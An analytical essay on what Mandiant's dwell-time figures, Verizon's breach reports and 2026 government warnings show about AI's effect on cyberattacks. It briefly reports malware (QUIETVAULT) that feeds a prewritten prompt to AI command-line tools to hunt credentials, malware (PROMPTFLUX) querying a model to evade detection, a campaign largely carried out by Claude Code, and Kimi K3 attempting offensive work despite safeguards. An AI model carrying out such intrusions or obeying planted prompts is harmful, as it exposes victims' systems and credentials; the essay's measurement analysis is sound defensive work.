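Espionage intrusions last much longer than most. Their median dwell time in 2025 was 122 days, the same as for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get jobs at foreign companies and send their earnings to the regime. In the IT worker cases, dwell time is roughly how long the person kept the job before the employer found out.

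Kutscher attributes the rise to 14 days to attackers' growing skill at evading defences. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a summary for executives, instead attributes it largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Such a change in the mix of intrusions Mandiant investigated could raise the median even if no attacker had become better at hiding.

Suppose that dwell times for criminal intrusions are spread evenly between 0 and 20 days and that espionage intrusions all last several months. If 10% of cases are espionage, the 50 shortest of every 100 cases all come from the 90 criminal ones, so the median is 20 × 50/90, or about 11 days. If espionage rises to 30% of cases, the 50 shortest come from 70 criminal cases, and the median is 20 × 50/70, or about 14 days. The median rises by about three days even though dwell times within each group have not changed.

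The published shares fit this explanation loosely. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), financially motivated groups made up 48% of the attackers it saw in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 55% in 2024, while the median dwell time fell from 16 days to 10 and then rose to 11. In 2025 their share dropped to 41%, the share of espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16%, and the median rose.

But these are shares of groups, and one group can be behind many cases. Mandiant tracks most of the North Korean IT workers as a single group. In the example above, a rise in espionage from 8% to 16% of cases would lift the median by only one day, from 10.9 to 11.9. The North Korean cases can't have added much either, because malicious insiders of all kinds accounted for 6% of intrusions in 2025, up from 5% in 2024. Without the number of cases for each type of attacker in both years, nobody outside Mandiant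 can work out how much of the rise in the median came from the change in mix.

### A small shift in the data

The share of intrusions found within a week fell from 45.1% in 2024 to 41.5% in 2025, while the share found within 30 days hardly changed, from 62.7% to 61.6%. The median lies between one week and 30 days, so the 3.6-point drop in the first-week share was enough to raise it noticeably. The share of intrusions lasting more than six months fell slightly, from 13.4% to 11.6%.

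Some of this may be chance. Intrusions with dwell times of more than five years made up 0.2% of the 2025 cases, which is consistent with one case in about 500. If Mandiant had 500 cases in each year, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as the one between 41.5% and 45.1% about a quarter of the time.

The regional medians also moved in different directions, rising from 10 to 12 days in the Americas and from 6 to 15 in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, but falling from 27 to 20 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The percentages for Japan and the Asia-Pacific are consistent with a sample of just 51 cases, so a few long spying operations could account for much of the change there.

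### When the attacker raises the alarm

Mandiant counts an intrusion as detected when the victim learns of it by any means, including a ransom note. The next table combines the 2025 figures with Google Cloud's figures for 2024.

| How the victim learned | Share of cases, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 | Median, 2024 | Median, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own discovery | 43% | 52% | 10 days | 9 days |
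| An outside body, such as the police | 43% | 34% | 26 days | 26 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 5 days | 7 days |

These figures undercut one of the more alarming statistics in the 2026 edition, that dwell time rose from 11 to 25 days when someone else told the victim. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) repeated it. The 11 days for 2024 seem to include cases where a ransom note told the victim, while the 25 days for 2025 are very close to the figure for cases where an outside body did. Dwell time in the outside-body cases alone did not change.

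The table also rules out the simplest explanation for the overall rise, a change in how victims learned of intrusions. More victims discovered the intruder themselves, which usually happens sooner than a call from the police, so the median should have fallen. The rise must come from how cases are spread around the median for each discovery route.

When an attacker reveals an intrusion with a ransom note, the attacker chooses when the dwell time ends, so the figure measures how fast the attacker worked. A quick, devastating attack therefore lowers the median just as quick detection does. In ransomware cases, the median was 5 days when the attacker announced the attack and 12 days when the victim discovered it. One likely reason is that the fastest attackers finish before anyone can notice them, which leaves mostly the slower ones for defenders to catch.

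### AI could move the figure either way

An attacker who uses AI to work faster may deliver a ransom note sooner, which shortens dwell time. A ransomware crew that worked as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra did on the Zero Energy range could have a dwell time of less than a day. Security teams that use AI to search their own records should also find intruders sooner. AI that helps intruders avoid notice lengthens dwell time. Mandiant has seen malware, including a family it calls PROMPTFLUX, that queries a language model while it runs to avoid detection.

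In the earlier example with 30% espionage, the median was about 14 days. If AI let all the criminals work twice as fast, so that their intrusions lasted 0 to 10 days, the median would fall to about 7. If AI instead helped them all hide for up to 30 days, the median would rise to about 21. If half of them worked twice as fast and the other half hid for up to 33 days, the median would stay at about 14 even though AI had changed every criminal intrusion, so a steady median does not show that AI has had little effect.

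The 2025 figures show no clear sign that AI sped up ransomware. Mandiant's analysts wrote that ransomware crews had sharply shortened their dwell times, but the share of ransomware cases found within a week fell from 56.5% to 48.1%. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group. The median time before that handover did fall sharply, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes this to the first group now often installing the second group's malware itself, which doesn't require AI.

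### Missing logs and missing victims

Investigators cannot date an intruder's entry without records from that time. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and some attackers delete the records of what they did. An intrusion that lasted 393 days may then appear to have lasted 90 or fewer.

This error has little effect on the overall median, since a case recorded as 90 days is still well above 14. It matters more for the espionage median of 122 days, because recording a longer intrusion as 90 days lowers that median. The true value is therefore probably higher. With a median of 122 days, more than half of the espionage intrusions would also have begun before the earliest entry in a 90-day log.

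Mandiant's clients are not a random sample of victims. SecurityWeek, covering an early edition of Mandiant's report, noted that the data came from hundreds of clients, many of them high-profile. A company that finds and removes an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire outside investigators, and a company that never notices an intruder has none. The data therefore leave out many of the shortest and longest intrusions. They also depend on which companies hire Mandiant each year. Technology companies overtook financial firms as its largest group of clients in 2025.

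### Mandiant's judgment on AI in 2025

Mandiant's investigators found AI used in some of the intrusions they examined. In one case, attackers tampered with a software package so that it installed QUIETVAULT, a program that steals login credentials. QUIETVAULT checked the victim's machine for AI command-line tools and, if it found any, gave them a prewritten prompt to search for configuration files. It then looked for the access tokens that developers use to publish code, and copied them to a public site. Mandiant also saw attackers use AI for reconnaissance, deceiving employees and writing malware.

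Even so, Kutscher judged that 2025 was not the year when breaches became "the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. This judgment carries weight because it draws on a year of work inside breached organisations.

Mandiant's verdict is weaker evidence about how much AI helped, because a phishing message or a piece of malware may contain no sign that a model worked on it. "Direct result" is also a demanding standard. When an employee gives a password to a convincing caller, that is a human failure, even if AI wrote the caller's script. The GTG-1002 campaign, which Claude Code largely carried out, dates from the same year, but it does not contradict the verdict, since a few such campaigns would hardly show among hundreds of ordinary intrusions. The verdict also covers only the period before Mythos Preview and the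 Astra models.

### Breakdowns that would make dwell time more useful

Dwell time is a sound measure of how long intruders went unnoticed in the cases Mandiant handled. The fall from 146 days to 14 over ten years is too large to be chance, although ransomware contributed to it. Dwell time also helps companies decide how long to keep their logs. It has almost no validity as a measure of AI's effect on attacks. A change of three days in one year is too small, and has too many possible causes, to justify a warning.

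It would help to have dwell times broken down by both type of attacker and means of detection. The time from entry to ransom note in criminal cases would show whether attacks were getting faster, and the time victims take to discover spies on their own would show whether concealment was improving faster than detection. Many people expect AI to shorten the first and lengthen the second, but those changes could cancel out in the overall median. To connect either change to AI, Mandiant would still have to record which cases contained traces of it.

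The number of cases limits such a breakdown. Dividing 500 intrusions among four types of attacker and three means of detection leaves an average of about 40 in each category, and far fewer in some. A change of a few days in one category would often be due to chance, so Mandiant would need to publish the number of cases beside each median, and probably pool its data with other firms that count the same way.

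## Counts of breaches: Verizon's annual report

Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, incident-response firms, cyber insurers and government agencies, whereas Mandiant's figures cover only the intrusions that one company investigated. The 2026 edition, the nineteenth, covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches, with victims in 145 countries. The report covers real cases, but it is published long after they occur.

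### What Verizon counts

Verizon defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. An incident counts as a breach only if a data leak is confirmed. An attack that floods a website with traffic until it goes offline is usually just an incident, because the attacker rarely takes any data.

The breach count depends on what investigators can prove. The 2026 edition includes 525 incidents involving lost or stolen equipment. Verizon classed 17% of them as breaches, compared with 82% a year earlier. The company thinks this may be partly because victims could not confirm whether anyone had looked at the data.

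Contributors keep their records in different formats, so Verizon converts each case into a common vocabulary called VERIS, which covers who acted, what they did, what they attacked and what damage followed. A case normally needs at least seven such details to qualify, though Verizon makes exceptions for confirmed breaches. The victim must be an organisation, so the figures exclude AI-assisted scams against private individuals.

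### A delay of 200 to 564 days

Each edition covers cases from 1 November to 31 October. Verizon published the latest edition, which covers the year to 31 October 2025, on 19 May 2026. The delay between breach and publication ranged from 200 days for a breach on the last day of that year to 564 days for one on the first. If breaches were spread evenly over the year, the average delay was 382 days. Like Mandiant's figures, Verizon's leave out breaches that nobody has found yet.

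The 2026 edition therefore contains no attacks that used the models released in 2026. Verizon says its data predate the latest advances in frontier models, and Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that the company had largely compiled the report before Anthropic released Claude Mythos.

If Verizon keeps to its timetable, a breach on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, will appear in its report about 407 days later, in May 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, after the window for that report had closed, so any breaches involving it would first appear in spring 2028. AISI's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up implies that an equivalent of Astra would by then have been free to download for about a year.

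### Software flaws overtake stolen passwords

The 2026 edition's main finding is that attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability. Exploitation overtook stolen credentials, such as passwords, as the most common way in. The table compares the last two editions. The sample sizes for 2025 come from ASIS International, a professional body for security managers.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
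|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 22,052 | More than 31,000 |
| Breaches | 12,195 | More than 22,000 |
| Breaches that began with exploitation | 20% | 31% |
| Breaches that began with stolen credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Known exploited flaws that organisations fully patched | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to patch them fully | 32 days | 43 days |

The percentages for how breaches began exclude breaches caused by employees' errors or misuse of their access, so the 31% is a share of about 20,000 breaches, which comes to roughly 6,200.

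The fall in stolen credentials is partly due to a change in how Verizon classifies breaches. In 2026 Verizon added pretexting to its list of ways attackers get in, and some cases it would once have counted under credentials moved to the new category. In a pretexting attack, the attacker deceives the victim in a live exchange, for example by phoning an employee and posing as the IT help desk. Without the new category, the share for credentials would have been 16%, still well below exploitation. Credentials are still more common than exploitation when all stages of an attack are counted, with attackers abusing them in 39% of breaches.

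### Whether AI caused the rise

Verizon's press release presented the finding alongside a claim that attackers were using AI to cut the time needed to exploit a known flaw from months to hours, but gave no figure from the breach data to support the claim. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) was more cautious, saying that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, though such research might sound like the most likely explanation.

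Timing alone does not settle the matter, because some attackers did use AI to exploit vulnerabilities in 2025. Even if all of the roughly thirty targets of the GTG-1002 campaign had been breached and counted in Verizon's data, they would have made up only 0.15% of the 20,000 cases. In Verizon's analysis of 793 banned Claude accounts, exploitation accounted for 32% of the ways into a network that users sought help with. But such requests are a poor guide to how breaches begin, as the case of phishing showed.

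Slower patching could have caused much of the rise without AI. Verizon measures patching using the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to repair in 2025, up from 11 the year before. One of Verizon's partners tracks every instance of these flaws on each machine. Four weeks after detection, 35% of instances were still unrepaired in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. The total number of instances also grew from 296 million to 527 million, although the number of organisations hardly changed. The number still unrepaired after four weeks therefore rose from about 80 million to 184 million, which gave attackers more than twice as many targets.

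*Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (Tenable, 2026) reports that organisations had left more than half of affected machines unpatched in nearly every product category. Tenable is a security company that contributed patching data to the Verizon report and sells tools for managing security flaws.

Many of the flaws were also old. Verizon looked at 991 flaws in CISA's catalogue that attackers had tried to exploit over the previous year. Nearly half of them drew attacks almost every day, and 80% of that group had been public since before 2024, so attackers had had years to learn to exploit them without AI. Slow patching and AI can both be part of the explanation, since faster attackers do more damage when defenders are slow. AI may also have helped attackers exploit some of the newer flaws.

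### More contributors and a few popular targets

Verizon's sample of breaches grew by more than 80% between the two editions. The company had recruited new contributors and begun collecting more cases in bulk from large extortion and spying campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups. If exploitation was more common in the new sources than in the old ones, its overall share would rise even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

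For example, suppose the old sources again supplied 12,000 breaches, of which 20%, or 2,400, began with exploitation. If new sources added 10,000 breaches, of which 44%, or 4,400, began that way, the combined share would be 6,800 out of 22,000, or 31%. A share of 44% is plausible because Verizon's figure is 47% for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, compared with 30% for North America, and the company has been working to widen its coverage outside North America.

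The new sources cannot explain the whole increase, because exploitation had already been growing for several years. They more likely inflated a real increase.

Flaws in a few widely used products also had a large effect on the count. In January 2025, attackers used a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software to break into hundreds of corporate networks. In July, others broke into hundreds more through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Four such campaigns with a hypothetical 500 victims each would account for 2,000 of the roughly 6,200 breaches that began with exploitation. Verizon attributes the growth of exploitation in simple attacks on web applications to several large cases. Breaches involving a supplier or its product rose from 30% to 48% of the total.

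The breach count is a poor guide to how many exploits attackers have developed, because one exploit can lead to hundreds of breaches. Any estimate of AI's share is also unstable, since it could change by hundreds of breaches depending on whether a model or a person wrote the SharePoint exploit. The rise in exploitation is good evidence that organisations need to patch faster, but very weak evidence about AI.

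### How large an effect would show

Suppose that 100 breaches occur in a year and that one class of attack accounts for five of them. If AI doubles that number to ten, the total rises by only 5%, even though the doubling would alarm specialists in that kind of attack.

Five percent of the 12,195 breaches in Verizon's 2025 edition is about 610, so doubling that number would add about 610 cases. The sample grew by more than 9,800, about sixteen times as many, so nobody could pick out the AI effect from the total.

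Shares are more sensitive than totals. In the example, the class would grow from 5% of breaches to 9.5%. Verizon estimates the random error in its breach figures at 0.9 percentage points, so a 4.5-point rise would stand out if nothing else had changed. But that margin covers only chance, not changes in who contributes data or how Verizon sorts the cases. Adding pretexting to the list lowered the share for credentials by three points.

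AI's effect also shows up in the shares only if it helps some types of attack more than others. If AI made every type of breach 5% more common, the total would rise 5% and no share would change.

### Breaches that nobody reports

Verizon acknowledges that many breaches go unreported and that victims never learn of many more. These missing breaches distort the trend only if their share of the total changes. Suppose 10,000 breaches occur in a year and 15% reach the statistics, for a count of 1,500. If the real number rises by 10% and the reporting rate holds, the count also rises by 10%, to 1,650. But if a new law raises the reporting rate to 20% while the real number stays at 10,000, the count rises by a third, to 2,000.

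Counts can also be too high. Ransomware groups publish lists of their victims to pressure them into paying, and Verizon warns that some groups repost old breaches or invent new ones to look more successful. It compared these lists with payments into the groups' cryptocurrency wallets. For the median group, about 9% of the publicised victims appeared to have paid. In a separate set of about 400 cases, 31% of victims had paid. Verizon suspects that invented victims explain part of the gap, although groups also tend not to publicise victims who pay quickly.

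Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of AI incidents combines how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often each use does harm. They separate the last two by dividing harm by exposure. For self-driving vehicles in the United States, recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles driven grew by a factor of about 3.3, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%.

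They could not do the same for AI-enabled cyberattacks and classed the trend as "unclassifiable". Carmakers and operators publish mileage, but attackers do not disclose how often they use AI, and failed attacks go unreported. Without a count of attempted attacks, twice as many AI-assisted breaches could mean that AI had made attacks more successful, or only that twice as many attackers had tried it.

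### Attributing a breach to AI

Even a complete list of breaches would leave AI's role uncertain, because victims rarely see evidence that attackers used it. Verizon's categories do not separate out AI use either, since a phishing email counts as phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their operations. It did not conclude that AI had increased the overall scale or severity of attacks, because a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. It judged AI's role separately for several types of attack:

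- AI had very likely contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes.
- Its contribution to the theft of data and credentials appeared limited and probably secondary to other factors.
- It appeared to have contributed to the faster development of attacks, but was again probably secondary.

The judgement on attack development is relevant to Verizon's main finding because it covers how quickly attackers turn published flaws into exploits. The evidence on patching supports "probably secondary" better than it supports the press release.

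These are expert judgements, not measurements. The judgement on phishing is the most confident because AI can clearly write persuasive messages and several sources describe attackers using it. Phishing accounted for 16% of breaches in both of the last two editions of Verizon's report, but this does not contradict the judgement, since much of the harm may fall on individuals, whom Verizon does not count.

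### An official register of ransom payments

Governments can shorten the delay by making victims report. Since 30 May 2025, Australia has required operators of certain critical infrastructure, and businesses with an annual turnover of at least 3 million Australian dollars, to tell the government within 72 hours of paying a ransom to cyber criminals. Its Department of Home Affairs describes the scheme in a contribution to Verizon's report.

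| | Verizon's report | Australia's register |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 200 to 564 days after the breach | Up to 3 days after the payment |
| Who is covered | Organisations whose cases reach a contributor | Larger businesses and certain infrastructure operators that pay |
| Who can see the cases | Anyone, as yearly totals | The government |

The register is fast but has low coverage, because only victims that pay a ransom have anything to report. Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and 31% of ransomware victims paid. If those proportions held in Australia, a register with perfect compliance would capture about 15% of breaches (0.48 × 0.31), and fewer once small businesses were excluded. Reports could also fall while attacks increased, if more victims refused to pay. In Verizon's data, the share that refused rose from 65% to 69% in a year.

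The three days also start at the payment, not the break-in, so the intruder may already have been in the network for weeks. Fast reporting doesn't help other defenders until the government shares what it has learned. The department's description of the scheme doesn't give the number of reports or mention any requirement to record whether the attackers used AI.

Even laws about AI incidents would miss most of these attacks. Mengesha and colleagues point out that California's law applies only to a few frontier developers, covers only the most serious events and does not require the state to publish the reports. A company that criminals attacked with an open-weight model would have no report to file under it.

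## Acting on early evidence: the government warnings of 2026

The main breach reports covering the summer of 2026 will not appear until 2027, so governments that wanted to warn companies sooner had to rely on measures that were available earlier. They issued several warnings between June and December, and there is now some record of attacks to compare those warnings with.

### From the spring tests to the June statement

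The warnings followed AISI's range results. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, and on 13 May AISI announced that a newer checkpoint had also completed Cooling Tower, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI later wrote that the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted international warnings.

The best-known warning came on 22 June, when the Five Eyes cyber security agencies told company leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that they expected frontier models to surpass the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They cited no test result, incident or statistic, so readers could not judge how strong the evidence was.

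The agencies advised leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, install patches faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse their response to an attack. They acknowledged that none of this was new. That made it suitable to recommend on limited evidence, since most companies would benefit from it even if the forecast proved too pessimistic.

The agencies gave no probability or number of attacks, and they did not specify what would be different once the months had passed. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) presented the warning as a forecast of attacks, although the agencies had written that adversaries were already using AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, presented it as a forecast of when dangerous models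 would be publicly released. Each of the three versions needs a different check, and the agencies' own wording is the hardest to check.

A day later, the head of New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC NZ, gave a more specific warning. In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, the agency head told organisations to prepare for a significant increase in both vulnerabilities and incidents, and for the resulting disruption to business. Vulnerabilities have clearly increased.

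### The NCSC's autumn warnings

On 21 September Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's NCSC, argued that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Martin (2026) set out the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and automated tools do well with clear signals. Defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken defensive action, such as a patch that takes down remote access, can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve each step. Chismon advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and not to wait for automated defence to protect them. He based his argument on incentives and feedback rather than a measured rise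 in attacks.

The NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He cited a surge in patches, with large suppliers fixing hundreds of flaws in one update and the Linux kernel project patching over a thousand in a month. He blamed years of neglected maintenance more than AI, and called for investment in replacing old systems.

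In the review, the NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence assessors use that phrase for a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. Horne's warning about the coming months used "real prospect", which is not on their scale, so it is harder to check than the 2028 forecast. The agency's headline for the announcement, *Cyber chief*, left out the probability and described the UK as "facing" such attacks within two years.

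Outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind these judgements. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its assessment of the threat to 2028, combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. Classified reports might show hostile groups adopting AI before any public indicator did, or they might add little to the public evidence. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the part of the review on AI, the NCSC says it thinks AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

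The September and November warnings seem to differ on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Chismon thought attackers could use AI more freely, while the annual review concluded that the "structural advantage" would stay with defenders, who own their systems and can monitor and change them. Both can be right if defenders have yet to use their advantage, and the review says it depends on investment. The government was already spending on that basis, with £70 million for a centre to find flaws in national infrastructure and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of defensive AI agents. A company deciding what to do this winter should give more weight to Chismon's view, which describes the present.

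### The December response to Zero Energy

The NCSC tied its next warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), to a single published result. The agency published the post, by Peter Haigh, on 1 December, the day AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, by the IT firm KBY Technologies, quotes the post's main points.

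The NCSC's advice was more demanding than June's. It said organisations should patch internet-facing systems within hours, monitor them continuously, and take offline any old system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Until they take such a system offline, they should assume that an intruder may already be inside it. The NCSC also said that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

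The hedges were also more precise. The NCSC warned readers not to take the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those below the government's basic security standards, and added that defenders could probably detect such attacks. But it didn't say how large that proportion was, which a company would need to know to estimate its own risk. A 60% chance that the models could break into 1% of networks calls for a different response from a 60% chance that they could break into a third.

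*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of AISI's less publicised caveats, which support this caution. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked any patches from September onwards. AISI also did not measure uplift, which is how much AI improves a human attacker's results. The test therefore supports a warning about what models can do alone, but gives little evidence of how much more dangerous existing criminals have become.

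### The record of attacks since April

In September Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November he reported that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Exploitation has increased, but by less than the number of serious flaws published. Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities, which Greig reported, averaged about 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, up two-thirds from about 11 a month in 2025. The number of serious flaws published in July was 3.3 times the 2025 monthly average. Part of the rise in exploitation may predate April, and the count does not show how many organisations attackers hit with each flaw. Evidence on the time from disclosure to exploitation is weaker still. The Five Eyes agencies wrote that AI was shortening it but gave no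 figure, and GPT-5.6 Sol took five hours to exploit a new fix in a test, not in an attack.

Individual cases show attackers adopting AI agents, mostly against easy targets. On 14 November Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, described several kinds of attacker using agent-based hacking tools (Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). He called the attacks fast and large in scale but judged the flaws they found unsophisticated and well understood. He thought this was now the normal background level of attack on the internet, and that the volume could overwhelm defenders without good routines.

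A more advanced case followed nine days later. Attackers used agents directed by Cairn, an open-source penetration-testing tool, to exploit a zero-day in a medical imaging application, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*. The agents tried to break in for a day before they succeeded, which would have given a defender who was watching a day's warning.

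### Why no matching surge has appeared

Five explanations fit most of these facts.

Attackers may have lacked access to the strongest models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write exploits. Kimi K3's weights became public in late July, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive work in government tests. But UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the best closed models. Lack of access is a better explanation for ordinary criminals than for states. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that China's 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress with its own system for finding flaws.

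Patching probably prevented some attacks, but it is unlikely to account for most of the gap. Software makers released more fixes, but a fix protects only those who install it. The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be using. Unless companies became much faster in 2026, many of July's flaws were still open in September.

Some attacks may have gone undetected. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage in 2025 was 122 days. At that rate, half of the spying operations that began on the day of the Five Eyes statement would have remained hidden until at least 22 October, a month after Martin's September report. A large hidden rise in ransomware is unlikely, however, because ransomware attackers announce themselves.

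Attackers may not have needed the new ability. The NCSC's annual review found that even state-linked groups often broke in through flaws that already had patches. During security tests over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real companies' systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Serious harm doesn't require AI. In October, attackers whom France identified as an Iranian military unit sabotaged refrigeration controllers in over 700 shops, causing fires and tens of millions of euros in losses. The French statement that Whitehouse quoted does not mention AI.

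Lastly, the warning may have been wrong about how soon AI would matter, or about how much it helps against networks with live security teams, which AISI's ranges lack.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for three kinds of evidence.

| Explanation | Attempts to exploit newly published flaws | Authorised AI attacks on defended live networks | Attacks once open models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
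| No access | Few advanced ones | Succeed | Rise sharply |
| Patching worked | Many, mostly failing | Fail where patches are current | Rise mainly among slow patchers |
| Undetected | Many, some succeeding unseen | Succeed without raising alarms | Depends on how many already have access |
| Not needed | Few | Succeed | Little change; familiar methods continue |
| Warning wrong | Few, or mostly failing | Fail even where patches are old | Little change |

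Attempted attacks are the quickest to measure, because firewalls and decoy systems record attacks that fail. Counting them would show whether patching worked or attackers lacked access, but not whether attackers had no use for the ability or the warning was mistaken. Authorised tests on real companies could answer that second question, because they show whether the ability works regardless of whether criminals want it. Hidden intrusions will show up only as investigators find them and establish that the attackers got in during 2026, which for some spying operations will take until well into 2027.

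On current evidence, limited access and lack of need seem the most likely explanations for the calm in criminal attacks, and undetected cases seem to partly explain the calm in espionage. These explanations lead to different forecasts. If limited access was the main obstacle, the calm will end when capable open models arrive.

### When a warning succeeds

Suppose that criminals broke into 100 of 10,000 companies last year, and an agency correctly warns that AI will double the number to 200 if no company acts. If half the companies act and their measures prevent 80% of break-ins, the unprotected half suffers 100 break-ins and the protected half 20. The total of 120 is a rise of 20%, not the 100% in the warning. If every company acted, there would be only 40 break-ins, and the forecast would look badly wrong even though it was correct.

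The right comparison is with the 200 break-ins that would have happened without the warning. In the example, one can work out that number from the companies that did nothing, which had a break-in rate of 2%, compared with 0.4% among those that acted.

Real companies are harder to compare because the ones that respond to warnings tend to have better security already. Researchers could allow for this by comparing how each group's rate changed from the year before. An agency could do better by offering help, such as free scans for exposed systems, to eligible companies in random order and comparing those it had reached with those still waiting. The Five Eyes agencies addressed everybody at once, which was the right way to spread a warning quickly but left no unwarned group for comparison.

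An agency whose warning was baseless can always claim that the predicted attacks did not happen because companies listened. To make that claim credible, it would need evidence that companies changed something after the warning, such as patching faster, and that attackers tried and failed.

### What repeated alarms cost

In January 2024, the NCSC forecast AI's effect on cyber attacks over the next two years. It stated its assumption that there would be no major AI breakthrough and asked readers to keep that assumption under review. A later assessment ran to 2027, and the current one runs to 2028. In 2026 the agency also issued warnings about patches, frontier models, automated defence and Zero Energy.

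Acting on each warning takes money and staff time, and haste carries risks. An organisation that installed 200 urgent updates a year without full testing, each with a 0.5% chance of disabling an important system, would cause one serious outage a year on average. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Chismon wanted a person to weigh each defensive action.

An agency can also lose credibility when no harm follows its warnings, though this is less visible. Suppose a board thinks an agency's warnings are equally likely to be good, with serious harm following half of them, or poor, with harm following a tenth. The board would estimate a 30% chance of harm after the first warning, enough to justify the £200,000 protection from the earlier cost-loss example, which is worth buying above 20%. If no harm follows, the board should begin to suspect that the warnings are poor. After two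 warnings without harm, its estimate for a third falls to about 19%, and it declines to pay.

That conclusion is sound only if the quiet periods are evidence of how reliable the agency's warnings are. If the board bought protection after each warning and the protection worked, harm would have been rare whether or not the warnings were good, so the board should barely have changed its estimate of the agency. In practice, few boards know whether they were lucky, protected or never a target.

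Agencies can limit the damage by matching each request to the evidence. The June advice took little effort relative to its benefits, so a run of quiet months would not make it a mistake. The December advice to patch within hours takes more effort, and the NCSC cited a specific result to support it. Agencies would also benefit from publishing dated forecasts with stated probabilities, so that people could judge them on many warnings instead of only the last one.

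### The planning window

The lead time that matters to most defenders is the time until capable models are free to download. AISI estimates it by testing an open model, finding the closed model with a similar score, and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed like closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. On cyber ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The table applies this lag of 4 to 7 months to three closed models.

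| Closed model | Announced or released | Open equivalent due | Days from 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Early August to early November 2026 | Already past |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Early January to early April 2027 | 33 to 123 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | Mid-March to mid-June 2027 | 106 to 198 |

A company that began work when the NCSC published its December post and needed 90 days would finish on 1 March 2027. That is in time for an open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, but up to 57 days late for an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which also solved Zero Energy. The NCSC expected comparable ability to reach open models during 2027. That forecast is less exact than the dates in the table, which makes it safer but less useful for scheduling the work.

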